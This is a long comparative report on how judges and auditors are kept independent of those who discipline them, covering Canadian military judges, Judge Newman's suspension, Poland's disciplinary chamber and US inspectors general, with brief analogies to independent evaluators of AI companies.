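None of these proposals would let Hale appeal against her own JAG. The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, as the highest military court is now called, could plausibly hear such an appeal. Its five judges are civilians with fixed 15-year terms, so they could overrule a JAG without risking a promotion or a posting.

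## Military judges in Canada

In Canada, a committee of civilian judges considers questions about a military judge's fitness, whereas in the United States the Judge Advocate General makes the final decision. The Canadian cabinet can remove a military judge only if the committee recommends it. But military judges are also officers, and the armed forces can prosecute any officer for breaking military law. Between 2018 and 2024, Canadian courts had to decide whether military judges can be independent of an organisation that may put them on trial.

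### The three conditions of independence

Canada's Charter of Rights guarantees a person facing criminal charges a hearing before an independent tribunal. *Canadian military justice update* (2021) recounts that the Supreme Court set out three conditions of independence in *Valente*, a case about a provincial judge. Security of tenure means nobody can dismiss a judge at will. Financial security means nobody can use a judge's pay to reward or punish rulings. Administrative independence means the court controls matters that bear directly on judging, such as which judge hears which case.

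In *R. v. Généreux* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada applied these conditions to the armed forces. The majority found that Corporal Michel Généreux's General Court Martial, on drug and desertion charges, failed all three. The Judge Advocate General picked a legal officer to act as judge for each trial, so an officer whose rulings displeased him might never sit again. Nothing formally prevented superiors from considering an officer's conduct at a trial when they wrote the evaluations that affected pay and promotion. The commander who convened the court martial also chose the panel members and the prosecutor.

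The Canadian court asked whether an informed and reasonable person would see the tribunal as independent, so Généreux did not have to prove that anyone had interfered with his trial. In *Mitchell*, by contrast, the American judges presumed that the Judge Advocate General followed the law. The Canadian court still accepted that Parliament could maintain separate military courts, and that these would have some ties to the military hierarchy.

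The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *Findlay v. United Kingdom* (1997). Alexander Findlay, a British soldier, had pleaded guilty at a court martial after threatening colleagues with a pistol. The officer who convened the court martial chose its members, all junior to him and under his command. He also appointed the prosecutor and had to confirm the sentence before it took effect. The European Court held unanimously that the court martial was neither independent nor impartial. By then Britain had passed a law that removed the convening officer's role.

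Canada has since rebuilt its system around the three conditions. Under the *National Defence Act* (1985), cabinet appoints military judges, who serve during good behaviour until the age of 60. The appointment also ends if a judge leaves the forces at her own request, so the forces apparently cannot end it by discharging her. An administrator supervised by the chief military judge convenes courts martial, and commanders have no say in who presides.

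Under the Act, a three-member committee inquires into military judges' pay every four years. The judges nominate one member, the Minister of National Defence nominates another, and those two members choose the chair. The minister must respond to the committee's report within six months but does not have to accept it.

### The Military Judges Inquiry Committee

The chief justice of the Court Martial Appeal Court appoints three of that court's judges to the Military Judges Inquiry Committee, according to *An insider's look at the changing landscape* (2016). They are civilians who also sit on other courts, so they don't depend on the armed forces for promotions or postings. In testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca, a government witness told MPs that having an outside authority choose the members was meant to safeguard judges' independence.

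The committee must open an inquiry if the minister requests one in writing, but the minister has no control over the outcome. Anyone else may send the committee a written complaint, and it can then decide whether to investigate. The chair may ask one member to examine the complaint first.

The judge is entitled to notice and a hearing, and may cross-examine witnesses. The *National Defence Act* lets the committee recommend removal on any of these grounds:

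- infirmity that prevents the judge from doing the job;
- misconduct;
- failure to carry out judicial duties properly;
- being in a position incompatible with those duties, through the judge's own conduct or otherwise;
- failure to meet the physical and medical standards for officers.

The first three grounds combine fitness and conduct in one procedure, as the EU's AI Act does. The last ground gives the armed forces some indirect influence, because they set the medical standards. A judge with a bad knee could fail those standards and still be able to run a trial. Even then, the committee can choose not to recommend removal, since under the National Defence Act it "may" do so.

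Cabinet decides whether to remove a judge whom the committee has recommended for removal, but it cannot remove one whom the committee has cleared. The committee must send its report to the minister and, if the inquiry was public, must also publish it. The minister can require a public inquiry but not a private one.

The committee's only remedy is to recommend removal. It has no express power to reprimand or fine a judge, or to suspend one during an inquiry. A judge who cheated on a small expense claim might deserve a lesser penalty than losing her career, but the committee could not impose it. Military discipline could, which is one practical argument for keeping judges subject to it.

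| | Inquiry committee | Military prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The minister, or the committee after a written complaint | Investigators and others who can lay charges; the Director of Military Prosecutions decides whether there is a trial |
| Who hears the case | Three civilian appeal judges | Another military judge, sometimes with a panel of five |
| Who makes the final decision | Cabinet, but only if the committee recommends removal | The court martial |
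| Possible outcomes | Removal or no action | Acquittal, or punishment under military law |
| Who can review it | Probably the Federal Court | The Court Martial Appeal Court, then the Supreme Court |

Suppose Commander Hale, the fictional American judge who excluded a confession, sat in Canada. The angry admiral could not rate her or choose her next posting. He could complain to the committee, but its members would probably tell him that the prosecution should appeal. If he learned that Hale had claimed for a hotel she never used, he could report her to the military police, and his motive might be revenge even if the allegation were true. Hale's protection would then depend on the Director of Military Prosecutions and the fellow judge who tried her.

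### The prosecution of the chief military judge

According to the Government of Canada, military investigators began looking into allegations about the chief military judge, Colonel Mario Dutil, in 2015. In January 2018 military police charged him over an alleged relationship with a subordinate and an allegedly false travel claim. He was the first chief military judge to face charges while in office, according to paNOW's *Criminal case against top military judge collapses, charges withdrawn* (2020).

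The regular prosecutors appeared before Dutil and his colleagues, so the case went to a special prosecutor, Lieutenant-Colonel Mark Poland. In June 2018 he sent eight charges to court martial (National Defence, *Special Prosecutor advances charges against Chief Military Judge*, 2018).

The chief military judge normally assigns judges to trials. Because the chief military judge, Dutil, was the accused, his deputy, Lieutenant-Colonel Louis-Vincent d'Auteuil, had to assign the judge, and he assigned himself. The trial opened on 10 June 2019, and the prosecutor withdrew four of the charges. Later that month d'Auteuil stepped down from the case because he had worked closely with Dutil and knew potential witnesses.

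D'Auteuil then refused to assign anyone else. Canada had only a handful of military judges, and he reportedly thought each of the others had a conflict of interest or spoke too little French to conduct the trial. The Director of Military Prosecutions asked the Federal Court, a civilian court, to overturn the refusal. In *Director of Military Prosecutions v. Deputy Chief Military Judge*, decided on 3 March 2020, Justice Luc Martineau called the situation "unprecedented", found d'Auteuil's decision reasonable and declined to order him to assign a judge.

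Eight days later, before any court had decided whether Dutil was guilty, the director withdrew the remaining four charges, which included fraud and making a false statement. National Defence's *Director of Military Prosecutions Withdraws All Charges against Chief Military Judge* (2020) reports that he cited the ruling and said he would not appeal.

The case failed because the system had nobody to try its most senior judge. D'Auteuil's refusal protected Dutil from a trial before a friend or a rival, but the public never learned whether the allegations were true. The inquiry committee did not have this problem because its members were civilians, but it could not have convicted Dutil of fraud. Cabinet could have appointed another military judge or used its power to name reserve judges. A civilian court could probably have tried the fraud charge, but not a purely military charge of conduct harmful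 to discipline.

The prosecution also shows that a charge can sideline a judge without a formal suspension. For more than two years, a deputy had to handle at least some of the work of Dutil's office. The military police were entitled to investigate him, and there is no finding that they acted in bad faith, but a weak or malicious charge could have the same effect.

### The 2019 discipline order

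While the Dutil case was before the Federal Court, General Jonathan Vance, who led the armed forces as Chief of the Defence Staff, made a standing arrangement for disciplining military judges. His order of 2 October 2019 named the Deputy Vice Chief of the Defence Staff as the commanding officer responsible for these matters. The order had a practical purpose, since military law relies on commanding officers to handle many disciplinary matters and judges could not sensibly do this for one another.

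The order nevertheless gave that role to a senior officer at military headquarters who reported to Vance through one superior. Defendants argued that judges could not be independent of the hierarchy if one of its members was responsible for disciplining them. In January 2020, in *R. v. Pett*, Military Judge Martin Pelletier declared that the order had no force where it concerned the discipline of judges. He let the trial continue because he considered the inquiry committee the proper body to deal with a judge's conduct.

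Vance left the order in place. Other military judges also ruled against it, and by August some were halting prosecutions because, they reasoned, an accused could not have an independent trial while the head of the armed forces ignored their rulings. Vance suspended the order on 15 September 2020.

The military judges had a stake in these rulings because they were deciding whether they themselves could face discipline. The judges in *Mitchell* had also ruled on their own independence. Canada resolved this difficulty through appeals to civilian judges. In June 2021 the Court Martial Appeal Court unanimously overturned the decisions to halt prosecutions. It held that military judges could be officers and still be sufficiently independent.

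### *R. v. Edwards*

Several service members appealed to the Supreme Court, which ruled on 26 April 2024. With the order suspended, they mainly challenged the *National Defence Act* itself, which requires military judges to be officers. All officers are subject to the Code of Service Discipline, the part of the Act that sets out military offences.

In *R. v. Edwards* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the appeals by six votes to one. Justice Nicholas Kasirer, writing for the majority, applied the reasonable-person test from *Généreux*. He concluded that such a person, knowing how the system works in practice, would not think that an officer's rank prevents her from judging independently. He held that the Charter requires military judges to be independent of the chain of command when they judge but does not require them to be civilians, although Parliament could choose civilian judges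 and some other countries have done so.

Justice Andromache Karakatsanis's dissent was narrower than the appellants' broadest argument. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2024), she would have struck down the scheme only insofar as it subjected judges to a disciplinary process run by military authorities. Under her approach, a judge could keep her rank and uniform, but her superiors could not discipline her while she held judicial office. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, an intervener in the case, had argued that judicial independence should never depend on presuming that the executive will behave well. Its *Supreme Court Underscore Importance of Judicial Independence in R v Edwards* observed that the dissent made the same point.

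Kasirer and Karakatsanis disagreed mainly about how a reasonable person would see the risk. An officer trying to influence a judge would not need to secure her conviction. An investigation could be enough to make her colleagues cautious, especially after the prosecution in the Dutil case lasted two years. The majority answered that the law already protected judges adequately from such pressure, including through the independence of prosecutors and the courts' power to stop an abusive prosecution.

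### The safeguards behind the majority's argument

Much of the majority's argument rested on security of tenure and the inquiry committee. Because only the committee can start the process of removing a judge, an angry general cannot remove her. The pay committee and the judges' control over assignments protect her against being punished through her pay or her assignments. These safeguards address most of the problems in *Généreux*, where a superior could penalise a judge without accusing her of anything.

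They are less useful against a disciplinary charge, which does not require the committee's consent. The main protection there is the Director of Military Prosecutions, because nobody can face a court martial unless the director or an officer authorised by the director signs the charge. That protection was limited when the court ruled. The law then let the minister appoint the director for up to four years and decide whether to reappoint, so a director who wanted another term had a reason not to annoy the minister. The Judge Advocate General could also issue instructions about a particular prosecution.

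If the director approves an improper charge, the judge can ask the court martial to halt it as an abuse of process. She would need evidence of the motive, as an American judge would under *Graf*. She would also need a colleague able to hear the case, and Dutil's trial collapsed because none was available.

The majority was probably right that an officer can judge independently. Its case for letting superiors start disciplinary proceedings against a sitting judge is weaker. Requiring the inquiry committee's permission before any charge went ahead would have kept judges accountable while making it harder to use a charge as a threat. *R v Edwards and Independence of Canadian Military Judiciary*, David and Fowler's critique of the ruling, likewise treats judges' exposure to the disciplinary code as one of the two possible sources of executive influence, alongside an inadequate separation of powers.

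An embedded AI evaluator could face the same difficulty. Suppose only an outside body could declare the evaluator unfit, but the AI company could revoke his badge for an alleged breach of its security policy. The company could then stop his work without the outside body's agreement, and it could choose when to enforce a rule that many employees also break.

### The Fish review and the 2026 reform

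Fish (2021), a retired Supreme Court judge who led the third independent review of the *National Defence Act*, proposed three years before *Edwards* that military judges become civilians. They could have earlier military experience but would no longer belong to the organisation whose members they tried. This would take them out of the ordinary chain of discipline and leave the inquiry committee to deal with their fitness for office.

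The usual objections are that judges need to understand military life and that officers may have more respect for a fellow officer. Requiring previous service would address the first. The second is harder to answer when a court sits near a battlefield, but Canada holds most courts martial at home. Another proposal would abolish the separate bench and give its small caseload to a military division of the Federal Court, which would also make it easier to find a replacement judge.

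The Parliament of Canada chose a more limited reform in *An Act to amend the National Defence Act and other Acts* (2026), which received royal assent on 18 June 2026. An earlier version had lapsed in January 2025. National Defence's *Government of Canada Strengthens Military Justice System Through Royal Assent* (2026) lists eight of Fish's recommendations that the new law implements. The law does not introduce civilian judges. Lawyers who serve below officer rank will become eligible for appointment, but every new judge must still come from the armed forces.

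The law will protect judges from being charged with service infractions, which are minor breaches that a commander handles at a summary hearing. Commanders will therefore lose their most convenient way to penalise a judge. Prosecutors can still bring more serious charges before a court martial, so the new rule would not have prevented the Dutil case.

Under the same law, Cabinet will appoint the Director of Military Prosecutions for a single term of up to seven years, so a director will no longer have to please anyone to be reappointed. But the law also exposes the director to more political influence by moving the power to issue instructions about a particular prosecution from the Judge Advocate General to the minister. The director must publish those instructions, but may wait until the prosecution ends.

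Parliament also made the director subject to a suspension procedure that doesn't apply to judges. If the minister requests an inquiry, cabinet may suspend the director in "exceptional circumstances", which include allegations of serious misconduct or a risk to national defence. A superior court judge can then hold a hearing and recommend anything from a remedial measure to removal. The range of penalties improves on the judges' all-or-nothing committee, but the suspension power is risky because cabinet can use it before any finding, and the suspension lasts until cabinet decides what to do.

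These changes depend on further cabinet orders. On 19 October 2026, the Government of Canada's consolidated *National Defence Act* still limited judgeships to officers and let the minister appoint the director for renewable four-year terms.

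## Civilian judges: the Newman suspension and Poland's disciplinary chamber

Canada leaves questions about a military judge's fitness to judges from outside the armed forces. Civilian courts also have to decide who oversees judges, and two recent cases went wrong in opposite ways. In the United States, federal appeals judge Pauline Newman's closest colleagues kept her from hearing cases for about three years without deciding whether she was fit. In Poland, politicians took control of the body that chose disciplinary judges, and the resulting chamber suspended judges over their rulings.

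### Complaints under the 1980 Act

American federal judges hold office "during good Behaviour", which in practice means for life. Congress can remove them only by impeachment, which takes a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate. This process is too cumbersome for dealing with a judge who bullies staff or has memory problems, so in 1980 Congress passed the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act, which lets judges handle such problems themselves.

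Anyone can complain about a judge to the federal appeals court for that judge's region, or circuit. The complaint must allege conduct that harms the work of the courts, or a disability that prevents the judge from doing the job. The chief judge of the circuit screens complaints and can also initiate them. If the chief judge neither dismisses the complaint nor considers the problem solved, he or she appoints a special committee to investigate, and sits on it. The committee reports to the circuit's judicial council, a larger group of judges that the chief judge also leads.

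The council can censure the judge privately or publicly, ask the judge to retire, or stop assigning the judge new cases "on a temporary basis for a time certain". It can also certify that the judge is permanently disabled, which allows the President to appoint an additional judge. The council cannot remove the judge from office, but in the most serious cases it can refer the matter to the Judicial Conference, the courts' national policy-making body, which may advise the House to consider impeachment. A judge who objects to the council's decision can ask the Conference's conduct committee to review it, but the Act bars most further review by a court.

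### The merits exclusion

The chief judge may dismiss any complaint that is directly related to the merits of a decision. For example, a company that loses a patent case has to appeal instead of accusing the judge of misconduct for misreading the patent. If the company alleges that the judge took a bribe from the winner, the chief judge can look into the bribe but not into whether the ruling was correct. Delay in a single case is normally not misconduct, but habitual delay in many unrelated cases can be.

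The exclusion is firmer than its counterpart for American military judges, which appears only in the discussion printed with the rule. It also covers complaints about the judges who apply it. In one Eleventh Circuit case, a woman accused a judge of mislabelling her earlier allegations as "merits-related" to protect a colleague. If every dismissal could become a new misconduct case, complaints could continue indefinitely. Her suspicion is still understandable, because judges themselves decide which allegations against other judges are merits-related.

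The exclusion protects a judge only when the complaint is openly about a ruling. Colleagues who disliked a judge's opinions could complain about her health instead, and Newman's lawyers allege something similar.

### The concerns about Judge Newman

Newman joined the Federal Circuit, whose cases include patent and trade appeals, in 1984. She has written more than 300 dissents, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court declines to take up suspended 98-year-old judge's bid*. In early 2023, when Newman was 95, Chief Judge Kimberly Moore told her she could retire or take senior status, a form of semi-retirement. Newman refused both, and Moore then opened a complaint herself, citing health problems in 2021, a fainting episode in 2022 and colleagues' worries about Newman's workload.

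The delays were the easiest concern to measure. The council reported that Newman took an average of 199 days to issue an opinion, compared with 58 for other judges, according to Managing IP's *Federal Circuit refuses to hand Judge Newman fresh cases*. The council stopped giving her new cases under a separate power to manage the court's business, and described this as "not a censure". The order had much the same effect as a suspension but required no finding about her health or conduct.

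The staff's accounts were more alarming. Zonebourse's *Une juge fédérale américaine, âgée de 95 ans* reported in May 2023 that Newman had repeatedly claimed, without evidence, that someone was hacking or bugging her phones and computer. She had also said that the chief judge had excused her from a court rule, but the judge she meant had left the court 32 years earlier and was dead. If these accounts are accurate, they justify a medical examination much better than her delays in issuing opinions do.

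A special committee of Moore and two other Federal Circuit judges ordered Newman to take neurological and neuropsychological tests, but she refused to take them with the specialists it chose. The committee then switched from investigating whether she was unfit to investigating whether her refusal was misconduct. Bloomberg Government's *Judicial Conduct Panel Denies Newman's Reinstatement Bid (1)* noted that all of her one-year suspensions have rested on her failure to cooperate. None has rested on a finding that she is impaired.

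| Date | Who acted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Special committee | Orders tests and refuses to transfer the inquiry |
| 20 September 2023 | Judicial council | Suspends Newman for one year |
| 7 February 2024 | National conduct committee | Upholds the suspension |
| 6 September 2024 | Judicial council | Suspends her for a second year |
| 22 August 2025 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the dismissal of her lawsuit |
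| 29 August 2025 | Judicial council | Suspends her for a third year |
| 24 March 2026 | National conduct committee | Upholds the third suspension and the refusal to transfer |
| 15 June 2026 | Supreme Court | Declines to hear her case |
| August 2026 | Chief Justice Roberts | Transfers the inquiry to the Eleventh Circuit |

### Her evidence and her colleagues'

The Judicial Council of the Federal Circuit's third suspension order, *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2025), gives the fullest account of the evidence. The council had more than a dozen staff affidavits, Newman's emails, some of her medical records and reports from six experts, three on each side.

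Newman's three experts had examined her and concluded that she had no disability. One of them, Aaron Filler, had scanned the blood flow in her brain. The other experts replied that doctors do not normally use such scans to assess cognitive impairment, and Filler accepted that his scan could not rule out every form of dementia. Another of her experts, Dr Rothstein, testified that he had advised Newman to take neuropsychological tests. Newman argued that her medical records confirmed her health, but they included notes of "memory impairment".

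Newman challenged the staff's accounts late and only in part. In 2023 her side dismissed the affidavits as "petty grievances" without disputing the facts in them. Two years later, she argued that her trouble with the court's computers came from a new sign-on system introduced in early 2023. The council answered that one technician had described a decline over the whole previous year, and another over several years.

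This evidence seems ample reason to request tests, especially since Newman's own expert recommended them. It doesn't establish that she is unfit, and the council was careful not to claim that it did. An outside panel might have made the same request, but she would have had much less reason to reject it.

### The refusal to transfer the inquiry

From the beginning, Newman wanted judges from another circuit to take over her case. *The 28 Times (And Counting) a Judicial Misconduct Complaint Has Been Transferred* (2024), a list kept by the court reform group Fix the Court, quotes the procedure in Rule 26. The Chief Justice can move a case in "exceptional circumstances" if the circuit's chief judge or its council requests it. The accused judge has no right to make that request, so Newman needed the consent of the colleagues she wanted to avoid.

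There were good reasons to grant it. Moore had suggested retirement, opened the complaint, and led both the committee that investigated it and the council that decided it. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Vecchione, Morris and Chenoweth, 2026) named her as a defendant in all three capacities. The council consisted of the court's active judges, so everyone who voted had worked with Newman, and those who had raised concerns about her workload were potential witnesses. In Canada, Lieutenant-Colonel d'Auteuil had stepped down from the Dutil trial because of similar connections.

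Other circuits have handled this differently. In a filing quoted by Fix the Court, Newman's lawyers said that no earlier complaint against an appeals judge had stayed in the home circuit once it reached a committee investigation. In July 2026 the chief judge of the Ninth Circuit asked for a complaint about Ryan Nelson, one of its judges, to go to another circuit, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Judicial Conduct and Disability Complaint Number 26‑90153* (2026).

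The council replied that it did not have to settle any dispute about Newman's mental state, only whether the tests had a reasonable basis and whether refusing them deserved a penalty. Her refusal was undisputed. But to decide whether the tests had a reasonable basis, the council had to weigh the staff's accounts and the experts' reports, and judges who had worked beside Newman for years would have found it hard to do so without preconceptions. She also had to take the tests her colleagues wanted before they would reconsider transferring her case to a neutral panel.

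Close colleagues are often the first to notice that someone is failing, so they are useful as complainants and witnesses, but they are less suitable as judges. AI evaluators would have the same difficulty if they disciplined one another, because their field is small. A panel that understood Larkfield's methods would probably include its rivals, former employees and friends.

### The rulings on her lawsuit

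Newman sued Moore and the council in 2023. A district judge dismissed the case the next year, finding that courts had "consistently affirmed the judiciary's authority to police itself", the Miami Herald reported. In *Newman v. Moore* (2025), a D.C. Circuit panel followed circuit precedent that bars courts from hearing claims that a council misapplied the Act or applied it unconstitutionally to a particular judge. The panel could consider only whether the Act was unconstitutional on its face, and it rejected that challenge. It held that any other remedy had to come from a judicial council or the Judicial Conference, according to Bloomberg Government's *DC Circuit Rejects Judge Newman's Appeal in Suspension Case (2)* (2025).

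The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case, which does not decide who was right. Mark Chenoweth, one of Newman's lawyers, complained in IPWatchdog's *High Court Denies Judge Newman's Case Against CAFC Chief Judge* (2026) that no court of life-tenured judges had ruled on the merits of her due process claims or ever would. *Judicial Conference Backs Latest Judge Newman Suspension* (Karp, 2026) reports that the national conduct committee did reject her constitutional objections. The committee's members are judges, but the D.C. Circuit treats such bodies as administrative. Newman has therefore had several rounds of review, all within the judiciary's own disciplinary system.

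The August transfer became public on 6 October 2026 (Perez, 2026, *Oldest federal judge, 99, gets new shot at proving whether or not she's mentally fit*). Under Rule 26, the transfer request presumably came from the Federal Circuit's chief judge or council, after three years of refusals. The Eleventh Circuit's council now has a judicial council's full powers in the case, so it could drop the demand for tests, repeat it or consider the question of disability. In *Uncertainty Surrounds Judge Newman's 11th Circ. Transfer*, Kass (2026) found lawyers worried about how much of the new proceeding would be public. The third suspension was due to expire on 29 August unless renewed, but Kass still described Newman as suspended in October.

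### When a suspension becomes a removal

Newman argues that her suspension amounts to removal, which the Constitution reserves to Congress (Bloomberg Government, *Oldest Federal Judge Asks High Court for Her Job Back (Correct)*, 2026). Her colleagues answer that she can end the suspension by taking a one-day, noninvasive examination. They add that if a long suspension counted as removal, any judge could defeat an investigation by refusing to cooperate and waiting.

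The suspension's defenders are right that a judge should not benefit from refusing to comply, but their argument puts no limit on how long Newman can be suspended. Each order ends after a year, and the council can then issue another on the same ground, so the suspensions end only when she complies, leaves or dies. For a judge of 99, this is little different from removal in practice, although she keeps her title and her salary, which the Constitution forbids anyone to cut.

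A suspension starts to work as a removal once no pending decision will end it. Length alone is a poor test, since a judge suspended for two years while a court tries him for bribery is still only temporarily suspended, because a verdict will end the suspension. Newman's suspension had no such end, because her colleagues would not decide whether she was disabled until she took the tests. It was probably working as a removal by the first renewal, when she had already refused the tests for more than a year.

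Newman denied that she was disabled, but her lawyers argued that if the council thought the existing evidence was strong enough, it should find that she was. The council replied that it could not certify a disability to the President without the tests. Congress could solve this problem by limiting such suspensions to, say, one year and then requiring judges from another circuit to decide on the available evidence. They could count an unjustified refusal to be tested against the suspended judge, who might lose but would have a decision on her fitness that a court could review.

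### How Poland built its disciplinary chamber

Newman's colleagues had no minister to please. The Polish judges who disciplined other judges owed their posts to a process that politicians controlled.

The conservative Law and Justice party, which came to power in 2015, argued that Polish judges protected one another. The problem was real, since judges had been responsible for disciplining other judges, and the public had seen embarrassing cases of theft and drunken driving among them. In a 2018 white paper, the government presented its reforms as a way to make a closed profession answerable to the public, and noted that politicians also help choose judges in established democracies such as Germany and Spain.

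Two laws passed in December 2017 put this argument into practice. Judges had previously elected 15 of the 25 members of the National Council of the Judiciary, which recommends candidates for judgeships. The laws gave that power to the lower house of parliament and ended the sitting members' terms early. Counting the politicians already on the council, the legislature and the executive now chose 23 of its 25 members.

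The other law created the Disciplinary Chamber within the Supreme Court. President Andrzej Duda filled it entirely with new appointees recommended by the reshaped council, and they earned about 40% more than other Supreme Court judges. The Minister of Justice, who was also the chief prosecutor, appointed the officers who brought disciplinary charges against ordinary judges. The chamber's president could choose which disciplinary court heard a case first.

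### The suspensions of Juszczyszyn and Tuleya

In November 2019 Paweł Juszczyszyn, a judge in the northern city of Olsztyn, was hearing an appeal from a decision by a judge whom the new council had recommended. To check whether that judge's appointment was valid, he ordered parliamentary officials to produce the lists of people who had backed the council's members as candidates. The minister ended his temporary assignment to the higher court. The president of his own court, Maciej Nawacki, then suspended him for a month. Nawacki was a member of the council, so the lists concerned his own election.

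One panel of the Disciplinary Chamber lifted that suspension in December. On appeal in February 2020, another panel suspended Juszczyszyn until his disciplinary case ended and cut his salary by 40%.

In 2017 Igor Tuleya, a Warsaw judge, ordered prosecutors to reopen an investigation into a disputed parliamentary vote by the ruling party. He let journalists listen as he gave his reasons. Prosecutors wanted to charge him with disclosing information from an investigation, but they needed the chamber to lift his immunity first. One panel refused, but in November 2020 an appeal panel lifted it, suspended him and cut his salary by 25%.

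Juszczyszyn's suspension lasted about two years and three months, and Tuleya's about two years. Both were interim measures, since neither judge had been convicted of anything. Both were also shorter than Newman's, so the length of a suspension is not a reliable sign of political interference.

### The European judgments

The European Commission took Poland to the EU's Court of Justice, which in April 2020 ordered Poland to stop the chamber from hearing disciplinary cases against judges. The chamber regarded judges' immunity as a separate matter and kept ruling on it, and it suspended Tuleya through one of those rulings.

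In its judgment of 15 July 2021 (C-791/19), the Court found that the chamber was not independent of the legislature and the executive. It based this finding on the combination of a politically chosen council, an entirely new bench and the bench's unusual powers over other judges, not on parliament's role alone.

The Court also ruled on disciplining judges for the content of their decisions. Polish law made "obvious and gross" violations of the law a disciplinary offence, and the government argued that courts had always read those words narrowly. The Court held that an error in applying the law or assessing evidence cannot by itself justify discipline. It allowed for discipline in exceptional cases, such as when a judge breaks the law deliberately and in bad faith, or through particularly serious and gross negligence.

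This protection resembles the American merits exclusion. Under the 1980 Act, however, the chief judge dismisses a complaint about a ruling at the outset. The European rule lets a disciplinary body examine the ruling to decide whether the error was serious enough to justify discipline, so it protects judges only if that body is independent.

Poland did not fully comply with a further interim order about the chamber and related restrictions on judges. On 27 October 2021 the Court's vice-president imposed a fine of €1 million a day. The Court halved the fine in April 2023, and it stopped that June, when the Court gave its final judgment. The fines totalled more than €550 million, which the Commission deducted from EU payments to Poland.

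In *Juszczyszyn v. Poland*, decided on 6 October 2022, the European Court of Human Rights found that the chamber was not an independent tribunal established by law and that the suspension had violated the judge's right to private life. It also found that the main purpose of the suspension was to punish him for checking the status of judges appointed through the new council and to deter him from doing so again. Courts rarely make findings about motive, and the American military court in *Mitchell* had declined to make one. In 2023 the European court also ruled for Tuleya and found a violation of his freedom of expression.

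### Where the accountability argument failed

The Polish government had a case for letting outsiders discipline judges. A panel of lay people, lawyers and judges from other courts could have tried a judge for shoplifting without favouring a colleague. This would not have required a minister to appoint the accusers, or an offence that covered the content of rulings.

Juszczyszyn was examining how the ruling majority had chosen the council, and Tuleya had reopened an inquiry into that majority's conduct in parliament. Their suspensions, the two best known, also had nothing to do with theft or drunkenness. Voters can hold a government responsible for a general law on judicial discipline, but not for individual cases if the judges who would expose the government's conduct have been suspended.

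The comparison with Spain was weak too. Spain's parliament needs a three-fifths majority to elect its judicial council, which normally forces rival parties to agree. Poland's law set the same threshold but allowed an absolute majority if that vote failed, so the governing party could choose the judges' representatives alone.

### After the chamber

Poland abolished the Disciplinary Chamber in July 2022, under pressure from the fines and from the reform conditions on EU recovery money. Its successor, the Chamber of Professional Responsibility, has 11 judges, whom the President chose from 33 names drawn by lot. The old chamber had lifted Juszczyszyn's suspension in May 2022, and the new one lifted Tuleya's that November.

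A new government under Donald Tusk took office in December 2023 and set out to undo the changes. Its justice minister, Adam Bodnar, used a power inherited from Law and Justice to appoint special disciplinary officers for particular cases. These officers took over proceedings against judges who had criticised the earlier reforms, and dropped many of the cases. This probably helped those judges, but it left a minister deciding who would handle an individual judge's case.

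Changing the law has been harder. In 2024 parliament passed a bill to let judges elect their representatives on the National Council again, but Duda sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing it. Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded him in August 2025, has also opposed measures that question the status of judges appointed since 2018. There are well over 2,000 such judges, counting promotions. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in 2024 against cancelling all their appointments without assessing individual cases. Many had no part in disciplining anyone, and removing them as a group would deny them the protection that Juszczyszyn and Tuleya sought in court.

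## Inspectors general in United States agencies

Inspectors general audit American government agencies from the inside. Fellow inspectors general can investigate a colleague and recommend removal, but usually only the President can order it. Pauline Newman's colleagues, by contrast, could suspend her themselves but could not remove her. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one evening. He kept Joseph Cuffari of Homeland Security, although a committee made up mostly of other inspectors general had found less than four months earlier that Cuffari had committed substantial misconduct.

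### An auditor under the agency's own roof

Congress created the post of inspector general in the Inspector General Act of 1978, in response to the Watergate scandal. Each inspector general runs an office of auditors and investigators who look for fraud, waste and misconduct in a particular agency. In August 2026 the research arm of Congress counted 70 inspectors general, according to Legis1. The U.S. Code requires the President to choose them "without regard to political affiliation" and solely for their integrity and their ability in fields such as auditing, law and investigations.

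Inspectors general work under the "general supervision" of their agency's head or deputy head, and nobody else in the agency may supervise them. Under the U.S. Code, neither official may prevent an inspector general from starting, carrying out or completing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena during one. The Secretary of Transportation, for example, could object to an audit of a bridge programme but could not order the inspector general to drop it. Inspectors general choose their own work, apart from the audits that Congress requires.

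An exception lets the heads of several departments, including Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security, halt an inquiry to protect sensitive matters such as intelligence, undercover operations or an ongoing criminal case. Congress receives notice when they do, so a secretary who used the exception to stop an embarrassing audit would have to explain it to legislators.

The inspector reports to Congress as well as to the agency. Twice a year she sends a report on her work to the agency's head, who must pass it to Congress within 30 days and may add comments. For especially serious problems, the deadline is seven days. This arrangement is weak because the reports go through the official whose agency they criticise. By April 2026 the Homeland Security inspector had posted no half-yearly report for two cycles. FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office* gave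 lapses in government funding and the need for the Secretary's sign-off as likely reasons.

### Notice, leave and replacements

The President may remove an inspector general, and the Act does not limit the reasons. Since 2008 the President has had to give both houses of Congress the reasons for a removal at least 30 days in advance. Barack Obama in 2009 and Donald Trump in 2020 said little more than that they had lost confidence in the inspector general. In 2022 Congress therefore replaced "reasons" with "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", according to the U.S. Code's notes on the amendment.

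Requiring the President to explain an inspector general's removal to Congress in advance is weaker than for-cause protection. The President could apparently comply by describing in detail what he disliked about one of the inspector's audits. But legislators would read his explanation while the inspector was still in office.

The rules are stricter at some agencies, as the Congressional Research Service (2023) sets out.

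| Type of agency | Who removes the inspector general | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet departments and other large agencies | The President | 30 days' notice to Congress, with detailed reasons |
| Smaller agencies with a single head | The head of the agency | The same notice |
| Agencies led by a board or commission | The board | The same notice, and written agreement from two-thirds of the members |
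| Postal Service | The governors | Agreement from seven of the nine governors, and only for cause |

In the second row, the head of the audited agency can dismiss the auditor, a position similar to that of a developer that hires its own evaluator. The two-thirds rule is an easy improvement, since no board member can dismiss the auditor alone.

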